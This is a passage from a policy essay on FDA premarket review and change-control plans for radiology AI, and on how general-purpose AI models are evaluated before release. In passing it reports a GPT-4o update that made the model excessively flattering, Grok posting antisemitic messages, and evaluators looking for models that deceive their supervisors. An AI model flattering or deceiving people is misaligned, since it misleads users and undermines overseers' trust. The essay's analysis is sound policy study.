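Youssef and colleagues found clear examples among CADx and CADe/x devices. Among CADx devices, the chain that began with QuantX and breast MRI led to Koios DS, which assesses breast lesions on ultrasound. Koios DS was then the predicate for EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound. Among CADe/x devices, OsteoDetect was the predicate for Transpara, a mammography program that later breast products cited most often as their predicate. BoneView, a fracture program, became the predicate for software that detects a collapsed lung.

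The study reports no mismatches among the 67 triage devices, all of which trace back to Viz.ai's stroke software. But fewer than half of them examine the brain, so Youssef and colleagues seem to have treated triage itself as the shared function. By that standard, Transpara and OsteoDetect also share a function, since both find and assess abnormalities. The amount of drift therefore depends on how broadly one describes a device's purpose.

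A device with an odd predicate can still be safe and tested. Reviewers can learn almost nothing from a wrist-fracture program about how well a mammography program finds cancer, but the special controls still require the mammography company to test its own product on suitable patients. The predicate mainly establishes which route the company may use, so most of the assurance about such a CAD device has to come from the special controls and the reviewers who apply them.

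Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works. For 56 of the 98 devices, Youssef and colleagues found no explanation in the public 510(k) summary of how the company had determined the right answers for its images. They found peer-reviewed publications for only 13.

Accuracy can also drift from one version to the next. A company that compares a new version with the previous one may need to show only that the new one is not worse by more than a set margin. In Hologic's 2025 study of Genius AI Detection 2.0, the margin was 5% and the confidence interval extended about 0.02 either side of the estimate. If the margin meant 0.05 on the AUC scale, a version that was truly 0.02 worse would pass such a test nearly four times in five. Five such declines would lower an AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, and the chance of passing all five tests would be about 29%.

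This is only an illustration. Companies usually try to improve their products, and nothing in the Genius results suggests a decline. But a decline could go undetected if each new version is tested only against the previous one. Comparing new versions with the original, or setting a fixed minimum level of performance, could rule that out.

### The 2021 proposal

The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, made the first attempt to remove 510(k) review. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the department proposed permanently exempting more than 80 kinds of device, including several kinds of CAD software. The FDA had relaxed its requirements for these products during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the department argued that the small number of problem reports showed premarket review was unnecessary. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal that April.

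In 2020 the absence of reports had helped the FDA justify a lighter review. The department now used the same sort of evidence to argue for no review at all, although a company could have sold software that made radiologists less accurate without anyone filing a report.

### Harrison.ai's offer

Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology software company, proposed a more limited exemption. It submitted its petition on October 22, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The exemption would let a company that already had a 510(k) clearance for a CAD device sell further CAD devices without new submissions if it accepted extra duties after release.

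The American College of Radiology describes those duties in its comments on the petition (ACR (2026)). The manufacturer would have to monitor performance under a post-market plan, give users a way to export the software's results, and put the instructions inside the program. It could sell the software only to sites that trained their staff, and users would need to be qualified to interpret the images without it. All the existing special controls would still apply, so the company would have to run the same kinds of tests as before, but the FDA would not review the test results before the product went on sale.

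The eligibility rules were broad. According to the FDA's (2025) notice of the petition, a new triage device would require an earlier triage clearance, but one clearance for a CADe, CADx or CADe/x device would make the company eligible in all three of those categories. A company whose only cleared product found tooth decay on dental X-rays could therefore have started selling software that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant.

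Harrison.ai's best argument is about products that look for many things at once. A radiologist checks a chest X-ray for more than one disease, and the company's software can assess more than 100 findings. But its nine FDA clearances cover only 13 uses in chest X-rays and brain CT scans, according to *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company's response to the FDA's decision. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the petition's claim that manufacturers often limit what they offer in the United States because of the regulatory burden.

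The cost could be a serious obstacle because reader studies require so many readings. VuCOMP's study of M-Vu required 11,760 for one task. A hundred separate studies of that size would require nearly 1.2 million readings, or about 39,000 hours of radiologists' time at two minutes each. A well-designed study could cover several findings at once, and many chest X-rays take less than two minutes to read, but even a tenth of that total would be expensive.

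Harrison.ai also argues that delay harms patients. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033, and says hospitals may not read X-rays taken at night until much later. If software could flag a treatable cancer on one of those X-rays, the harm from keeping it off the market would never appear in device reports. The company wants the FDA to track how often companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. The request is sensible because the FDA counts refusals and withdrawals but does not systematically count products that become narrower during review.

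This argument is still incomplete without evidence that the extra findings would help patients. The company says AI assists with about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, a fraction of the level in Europe and Asia, but that comparison doesn't show whether patients are healthier where AI is used more. Early CAD was also widely used in American clinics, and patients seem to have gained little from it.

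### The comparison with Europe

Europe's rules are closer to what Harrison.ai wanted, although they aren't looser in every respect. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis falls into at least class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The manufacturer pays a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national government, to assess its devices. For most products in the medium-risk classes, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical files of a representative sample of its products.

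A European manufacturer can therefore sometimes add a product without a full outside review of that product's evidence. But the notified body still audits the manufacturer regularly and may pick the new product for its next sample. The current regulation is also stricter than the rules it replaced, which let the makers of many diagnostic programs certify their own products.

Sales in Europe can produce useful evidence. MASAI and PRAIM both tested commercial mammography software in European screening programmes, and Harrison.ai wants the FDA to accept more clinical data from abroad. Accepting such data would address part of the company's complaint without removing premarket review, but the FDA would have to consider whether results from programmes where two readers check each mammogram apply to American clinics where one does.

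### What the commenters wanted

Harrison.ai counted 48 public comments on the petition, and Carey reports that a majority opposed it. But in a sample of 20 comments, Innolitics (2026) found six in favor, six opposed and eight in favor only under certain conditions.

The Radiological Society of North America, another large professional body, opposed the exemption (RSNA (2026)). It mainly objected that success with one product is weak evidence about the next. Mammograms, CT scans and MRI scans differ in their physics and in the errors they produce, and software that works in one hospital can do worse in another. The society also argued that failures may go unnoticed, because a missed finding or a delayed diagnosis does not look like a malfunction. It added that systems for monitoring AI devices after release were too underdeveloped to replace premarket review.

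The society agreed that the current rules cause problems, especially when they prevent companies from updating software to keep it accurate. It proposed mandatory change control plans and a system for both radiologists and manufacturers to report poor performance to the FDA.

The American College of Radiology neither endorsed nor rejected the petition. Its members worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking software to hospitals, which would do it unpaid. A large teaching hospital might be able to test a product on its own patients, but a small practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Members also feared that many new products could arrive at once, faster than the FDA could find and correct problems.

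If the FDA granted an exemption, the College wanted public summaries of each device's performance to replace the missing 510(k) summaries. It also suggested that manufacturers file their evidence confidentially with the agency and sell exempt products only to sites that took part in an independent national registry. A registry could compare performance across hospitals and might reveal a decline that no single site would notice. The College runs a registry itself, Assess-AI, so it had an interest in this proposal.

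One of the College's suggestions would have loosened the evidence requirements further. The College argued that if only people qualified to read the images could use the software, reader studies might become less relevant and the FDA could rely on standalone tests. Harrison.ai supports a similar idea. Standalone tests would be much cheaper for software that detects many findings, but the history of ImageChecker is a reason for caution about relying on them, and reader studies at least measure whether people act on the software's output.

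### The refusal

The FDA refused the petition in a 16-page letter on April 1, 2026. It argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that it had no legal basis for granting one (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). The petition would have counted as granted if the agency had not responded within 180 days, and it replied about three weeks before that deadline.

In deciding whether a class II device needs a 510(k), the agency generally considers four factors:

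1. The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks that come from its inherent characteristics.
2. The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
3. Users will readily notice changes that could affect safety or effectiveness before they cause harm, or those changes will not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
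4. Changes are unlikely to put the device in a different class.

Much of the disagreement concerned the third factor. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily detect important changes because they look at the same images as the software. The FDA replied that radiologists often do not know the right answer when they see the software's output. A radiologist who sees a mark on a mammogram cannot say for certain whether it is a false alarm unless the woman has a biopsy. The agency is right about individual patients. A hospital that collected results over several years might notice a change in accuracy, but many patients could receive a wrong diagnosis in the meantime.

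The FDA also objected to letting manufacturers judge the risk of their own devices and decide what monitoring was proportionate. According to Carey, the agency said the petition gave it no way to evaluate each manufacturer's monitoring plan. This was a serious weakness because Harrison.ai had offered these plans in place of premarket review, so the FDA would have had to trust manufacturers both before and after their devices reached the market.

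The agency's most striking evidence was that it had put on hold every 510(k) it cleared under one CAD product code over several years, meaning that reviewers paused the review while the company addressed their questions. In every case the reasons included problems with the methods or results of performance testing, and many of the companies already had authorisation for another CAD device.

This undermines the idea that one clearance shows a company can test its next product properly. Harrison.ai argued instead that when every applicant runs into trouble, the requirements themselves may need another look. Both explanations could be partly true. Companies may have run poor tests, and the FDA may have been unclear about what it wanted, as Innolitics' remarks on the agency's varying expectations suggest.

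The figure would be more informative if the FDA had said what happened during the holds. Review changed what reached patients if a company had to repeat a failed study, raise a cut-off or drop a claim, but it made little difference to the product if the company only explained its statistics more clearly. The figure also covers only submissions that the FDA eventually cleared, so it leaves out any products that companies abandoned after the agency raised objections. Premarket review may have mattered most in those cases.

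The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans to get some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that these plans would not solve its main problem, the amount of evidence required for software with many findings.

The FDA published the formal order in mid-September 2026, more than four months after the legal deadline. PYMNTS's *FDA Keeps Radiology AI Revenue Tied to Premarket Clearance* (2026) reported that all four kinds of CAD device still need a 510(k). According to 康's *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site Yam, the FDA concluded that neither the petition nor the public comments had shown premarket notification to be unnecessary. The FDA therefore did not have to prove that the exemption would cause harm, because the burden of proof was on those who wanted to remove the review.

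### Looser rules for other products

The FDA was willing to drop premarket review for simpler devices. In February 2026, it proposed a list of class II products that would no longer need a 510(k) (FDA, 2026). The list included manual versions of the uterine tenaculum, an instrument for gripping the cervix, whose important characteristics are well established. It did not include powered versions, which have a more complex design and carry additional risks.

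Manufacturers did not support every exemption on the list. AdvaMed (2026), the industry's main trade association, asked the FDA to keep reviewing compression sleeves that help prevent blood clots. It warned that poor products could harm patients and put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. Premarket review costs established companies money, but it also keeps out competitors. Harrison.ai's proposal would have lowered that cost for companies that already had a clearance, while newcomers would still have needed a full review.

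The agency also narrowed what it treats as a device. Under its previous policy on wearables, a product that estimated blood pressure counted as a medical device because blood pressure is so closely tied to disease. The 2026 guidance gives more weight to what the manufacturer claims the product is for, according to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

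In January 2026, the FDA made a similar change for decision-support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. The agency had previously regulated programs that offered a single recommendation. According to press coverage quoted by the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, companies can now sell these programs without review if the programs meet the FDA's other criteria. The coverage suggested that this could allow unregulated generative AI to do some medical tasks, such as summarising a radiologist's findings.

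The law that exempts some decision-support software from FDA review does not exempt programs that analyse medical images, such as CAD devices. A program that looks for a tumour on a scan therefore still needs review, while one that summarises the radiologist's report may not. Yet a doctor could miss the tumour if either program leaves it out. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

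## How approved software may be changed

The FDA authorises a particular version of a CAD device, because the test results apply only to that version. If a company retrains a neural network on more mammograms, the new network may mark different places even if its name and intended use stay the same. Its accuracy could improve on average but get worse for women with dense breasts, and the company would not know without testing it again. Cytyc modified the ThinPrep imager after its main trial and then retested it.

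According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI, companies generally lock their software after authorisation, so a device changes only when the company releases an update. Unlocked software could in principle keep learning from the images it processes in hospitals.

### The manufacturer decides first

Under federal regulations, a company needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes this judgement itself. If it decides a change doesn't need a new 510(k), it documents the change in its files and releases the update without asking the FDA. If that decision is wrong, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded.

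The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is the agency's guidance on which software changes need a new 510(k). According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the 2016 draft said that a security fix that affects nothing else would usually not need one, and neither would a change that only returned the device to its cleared specifications. A change that could create a hazardous situation or affect how the device works clinically probably would. Manufacturers care a great deal about which changes require a submission. An earlier FDA draft, from 2011, caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start over, according to the National Law Review.

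DeepHealth followed the ordinary route when it updated the algorithm in Saige-Dx, a program that marks and scores suspicious findings on mammograms. It filed a new 510(k) in June 2025, and the FDA (2025) cleared the new version 54 days later. The company had compared the old and new versions on 2,002 mammograms, 259 of them with cancer, and relied on its earlier reader study for evidence that the software helps radiologists.

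The rules are weakest for changes that companies don't file. The FDA may discover these changes during an inspection, but otherwise it has little reason to look for them. A company that expects a review to take months has an incentive to call a change minor. Even an honest company can misjudge, because it has to predict whether a change could matter, and it may be able to find out only by running the study it hopes to avoid. Accuracy can also drift across unfiled updates, and the FDA would not see even the comparison between versions that a 510(k) contains.

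The rule can also discourage useful updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on similar European rules, reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and scanners change.

### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company make planned changes to a device without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device.

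The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), updated a version from December 2024. It covers all three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

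A plan consists of a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. MammoScreen 4, a mammography program from the French company Therapixel, marks suspicious findings and scores them from 1 to 10. The FDA (2025) cleared the device in July 2025 along with its plan, which is fairly narrow.

The description lists two modifications. Therapixel may extend the program to images from GE machines without retraining it. It may also retrain the program to handle images from another manufacturer's machines, and may include GE images in that retraining if the first modification fails.

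The protocol covers how Therapixel will manage its data, retrain the network, evaluate the result and release the update. The company has to show that the software performs about as well on the new manufacturer's images as on images from Hologic machines. It must compare performance on whole exams, each breast and individual findings. These are all standalone tests, so the plan relies on the assumption that if the software is equally accurate on the new images, it will help radiologists equally.

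The acceptance criteria say what counts as a pass. For most combinations of images, the requirement is:

lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for (AUC on new images − AUC on Hologic images) ≥ −0.02

This requirement is stricter than it looks. On ordinary two-dimensional Hologic mammograms, the program had an AUC of 0.89 for whole exams, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 0.91. If Therapixel tested it on GE images from different women and got an equally wide interval, the interval for the difference between the two AUCs would extend about 0.028 (the square root of 0.02² + 0.02²) either side of the estimate. The program would then pass only if its AUC were at least about 0.008 higher on GE images than on Hologic images. To pass with a slightly lower AUC on GE images, the company would need larger test sets for both makes of machine.

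The second modification also has fixed minimums for paired comparisons. The lower limit of the AUC's confidence interval must meet a minimum of between 0.83 and 0.90, depending on the images and the type of measurement. These minimums guard against a gradual decline over several updates.

Therapixel must email users at least two weeks before an update, and users can opt out during that time. This gives hospitals some control, although few could test the new version in two weeks.

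### What MammoScreen's plan leaves out

A change outside the plan goes back to the ordinary rule.

| Change to MammoScreen 4 | Does it need a new submission? |
|---|---|
| Accepting GE images without retraining | No, if it passes the tests in the plan |
| Retraining to accept images from a manufacturer other than Hologic and GE | No, if it passes the tests in the plan |
| Accepting extra views and new combinations of current and earlier exams | Not in the plan; Therapixel filed a new 510(k) |
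| Retraining to find more cancers on Hologic images | Not in the plan; probably yes |
| Clearing mammograms that no radiologist will read | Yes, because this is a new intended use |

Therapixel seems to have used the plan already. Its next version, MammoScreen 5, works with GE images, but the FDA (2026) summary does not list this as a new feature. The new features it lists are the extra views and exam combinations in the third row of the table. Although the algorithm had not changed, the company tested the software on exams from 9,789 patients and waited 113 days for clearance.

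Under its plan, Therapixel could retrain its network for another manufacturer's machines without filing a 510(k), but it filed one to use the same network on a few more views. The second change seems less risky than the first. The changes a company can make without filing depend heavily on what it thought to list in its plan, and that list may not reflect how risky each change is.

A new submission doesn't guarantee a tougher test. When DeepHealth added images from Siemens machines to Saige-Dx, it filed another 510(k), which the FDA (2026) cleared that June. DeepHealth's main analysis compared the AUC on all 2,425 mammograms in a test set with the AUC when the 509 Siemens exams were left out. Because Siemens exams made up only about a fifth of the set, a drop of 0.05 on Siemens images might have lowered the overall AUC by only about 0.01. DeepHealth also checked each manufacturer separately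 and reported similar trends, but only as a secondary analysis. Therapixel's plan tests the same kind of change better, because it requires a direct comparison between the new manufacturer and Hologic.

### A broader plan and its first update

Fibresolve, from the California company Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In November 2025, the FDA cleared a plan for changing the software that lets Imvaria alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests (FDA, 2025). The intended use must stay the same, and the model must keep its original CT input.

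This comes close to letting the company replace the model. The public version of the impact assessment also has little detail. For all three changes, it lists better performance as the main benefit, worse performance as the risk, and testing the model as the remedy, which would be true of almost any software update. A useful assessment would cover which patients a change might harm and how the company would notice the harm.

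*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the plan. Imvaria's chief executive is one of its authors. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity along with the scan. If any of these is missing, the program falls back on version 1.

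The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 and gave 26 false alarms, while version 1 identified 34 and gave 29. These differences could easily be due to chance. To pass, version 2 had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on sensitivity and specificity. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so a version that found three fewer patients than version 1 would probably have passed too.

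The plan also set a fixed minimum by requiring version 2 to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. But Imvaria tested version 2 on the same 300 patients it had used to validate version 1, so the result has the usual weakness of a reused test set, even though the company trained version 2 on other people. Public documents also conflict on when the plan began. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues trace it to Fibresolve's original authorisation, while the FDA recorded it as an addition to the original device. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how long before the test Imvaria settled on the ten-point margin.

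### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Public documents for 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users.

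A separate review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, about 4% of the 870 on the FDA's list. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so the plans are becoming more common. None of the public summaries specified how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining.

Dabek and colleagues could not identify why companies were holding back. One likely reason is that a company has to foresee its changes when it applies. Therapixel knew it wanted to support other mammography machines, but a company often can't describe the training method that will be best next year. The FDA nevertheless pointed Harrison.ai to these plans when it refused the company's petition.

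### What triggers a new evaluation of a general-purpose model

Developers can change a general-purpose model after evaluating it. They can train it further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. They can also connect it to tools such as a web browser, or adjust the filters that block dangerous requests.

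Even a change that leaves a model's weights alone can affect its behavior. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X after the company changed the chatbot's instructions. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause. A few months earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company's standard tests and trials with users had looked good, although some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Like a CAD manufacturer, OpenAI had to decide whether a change was important enough to hold back, and it misjudged.

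The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models and to some changes to existing ones. It covers changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, or adding major features, if the change means that earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. It also covers smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. As under the ordinary 510(k) rule, the developer decides whether the old evidence still holds.

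The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, used more concrete triggers. It required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power (training computation adjusted for better methods). It also required one after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. The second trigger is useful because small improvements can accumulate even when none seems important by itself. But neither trigger clearly covers a weakened filter, which can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

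For high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices, the EU's AI Act has a closer equivalent to the PCCP. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to such a system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition has to be.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that signs it must assess a model's systemic risks before release and explain in a report why they are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined", for example by further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new kinds of use or serious incidents. If the cause is a change the developer is making itself, it must update the report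 before releasing that change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code covers more kinds of change than a rule based on training computation would. The developer still makes the first judgement, but the six-monthly deadline limits how long a mistake can go unexamined.

### Writing a PCCP for a general-purpose model

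A developer could list changes to the system, rather than uses, in the description of modifications. The developer might state that the weights will stay fixed, that any new tools will come from a named list, and that a new system prompt will not relax particular safety instructions. Further training is harder to describe this way, because training for one skill can alter other behaviour. The developer could limit the amount and purpose of the training, but couldn't guarantee that its effects would stay within those limits.

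The protocol is easier to adapt. A developer could commit to a set of tests, hide some of them from the people training the model, and run them on the complete product, including its prompt, tools and filters. Automated tests need no patients or radiologists, so repeating them for every update would cost much less than a new reader study.

Developers can set acceptance criteria for specific dangers. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a set of requests for help with weapons, and the developer wants to show that an update lowers this by no more than half a percentage point. If the update makes no difference, the developer would need to test each version on about 6,200 requests to have an 80% chance of passing. A drop of half a point would let 50% more of the dangerous requests through. The test is also weak evidence of how the filter would perform against attackers who change their methods, a problem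 that tumour-detection software doesn't face because tumours don't adapt to it.

A general-purpose model has no overall measure equivalent to MammoScreen's AUC. An update could make the model better at programming and worse at recognising a medical emergency, and no single score would show whether that was acceptable. The developer could set a separate minimum score for each use it knows about, but people would still rely on the model for other uses.

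This makes the impact assessment the hardest part to write. Therapixel knows that a bad update would mainly cause missed cancers and false alarms among women having mammograms. The developer of a general-purpose model can assess a short list of severe dangers, as the EU's code requires, but it can't list everyone whose work or health might depend on the old behaviour. For those people, advance notice and the option to stay on an older version may be more useful than a longer assessment. Some developers already offer dated versions of their models to business customers, who can test an update on their own tasks before switching. Users of consumer chatbots usually get the new version without that choice.

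## How general-purpose AI is evaluated before release, and how far the device model fits

A rule about retesting an updated model helps only if somebody tested the first version properly. The maker of a new CAD device has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. Neither the United States nor Britain has a comparable rule for general-purpose AI, so the developer decides when a model is ready, and outsiders can usually examine it before release only if the developer lets them.

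### Who tests models now

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They give a model large sets of questions with known answers, assign it practical tasks such as breaking into a dummy computer network, and pay people to try to get past its safeguards. For the most serious risks, mainly hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, they compare the results with capability thresholds they have set themselves. Most publish a summary, known as a system card, when they release the model.

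A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but the state does not approve models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Some developers also give outside evaluators early access. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long and complex a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people supervising it. The University of North Carolina did similar work for VuCOMP when it ran the standalone study of M-Vu. But VuCOMP had to submit the results to the FDA, whereas an AI developer can release a model regardless of what an evaluator finds.

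The main US government tester is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. President Trump then ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, and the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of demonstrable risks, such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

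In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The public knows little about what these tests found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

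Britain's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. By October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). By contrast, a CAD manufacturer could not skip FDA review at another government's request.

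### The order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the American government's role more formal. It tells several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to help the partners strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool.

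Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the window to 30 days. That is short by the standards of device review. The FDA has taken roughly two to nine months to review updates to mammography programs.

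The bigger difference is that the FDA has to reach a decision and can put an application on hold until the company produces better tests, whereas the order does not say what the government should do if it finds something alarming on day 29. The Congressional Research Service adds that a major developer could decline to take part, and that the criteria for covered models could prove too narrow.

There are good reasons to classify a hacking benchmark, since a published one would give attackers ideas and developers could train their models on it. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges each model against it, with nobody outside to check the result. The FDA also writes requirements and then applies them, but its special controls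 are public, and it put the evidence for PAPNET and AutoPap to a panel of outside advisers.

### What has happened since the order

The US administration finished the details of its voluntary hacking tests at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. As of September 10, the White House still had not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

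Some companies had seen a preview of the framework, however. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. A small AI developer that hasn't seen it can't plan for it, whereas a small company can read the FDA's rules for mammography software before writing any code.

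The government also showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. During the summer, Anthropic widened access to two powerful models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the only practical way Anthropic could find to comply was to shut the models down. Fable came back weeks later with tighter safeguards. Anthropic said officials had tested the model and assured the company that it was safe. Londoño writes that the government based its later decision on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation.

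When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, it gave the company a 16-page letter, but Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Whether or not the government was right about Fable, other developers learned very little about which test results would get a model withdrawn, so they could not use the case to design better tests.

The testers have also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to two of the president's advisers. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

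### Benchmarks and uplift trials

Most parts of a device review have some counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Device review | Closest counterpart for a general-purpose model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses | People can still use the model for almost anything |
| Standalone test | Benchmark | Results depend on the model's prompt, tools and safeguards |
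| Reader study | Trial of whether the model helps people do a dangerous task | The developer hopes to find no effect |
| Reference standard | An answer key, or a break-in that works | Nobody has one for rare catastrophes |
| FDA decision | The developer's decision to release | No regulator has to agree |

A benchmark resembles a standalone test because it compares the software's output with right answers and involves no human user. The resemblance is closest in tests of hacking. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that a software vulnerability either exists or doesn't, and the model either exploits it or fails. That is a firmer reference standard than most CAD studies have had, because a tester can see whether an attack has opened a locked file, while pathologists can disagree about a cell. A benchmark score tells us much less about a model's ability if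 the same problems were in its training data.

A tester also has to choose which version to test. The FDA asked makers of Pap smear readers to test the final production model. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is the right way to learn what a thief or a determined attacker could get out of the model, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards on the released product work, so a tester needs results for both versions.

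Even a good benchmark is weak evidence of what people will manage to do with a model. M-Vu's standalone accuracy was a poor guide to whether it helped radiologists, and a model's accuracy on hard virology questions is a poor guide to whether it helps its users. They still have to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the physical work. An uplift trial measures the model's help directly by giving some people the model and others only ordinary sources, then comparing how far each group gets.

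Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one with access to large language models and one with only the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, as the FDA wants device companies to do, and the investigators did not know which group each person was in.

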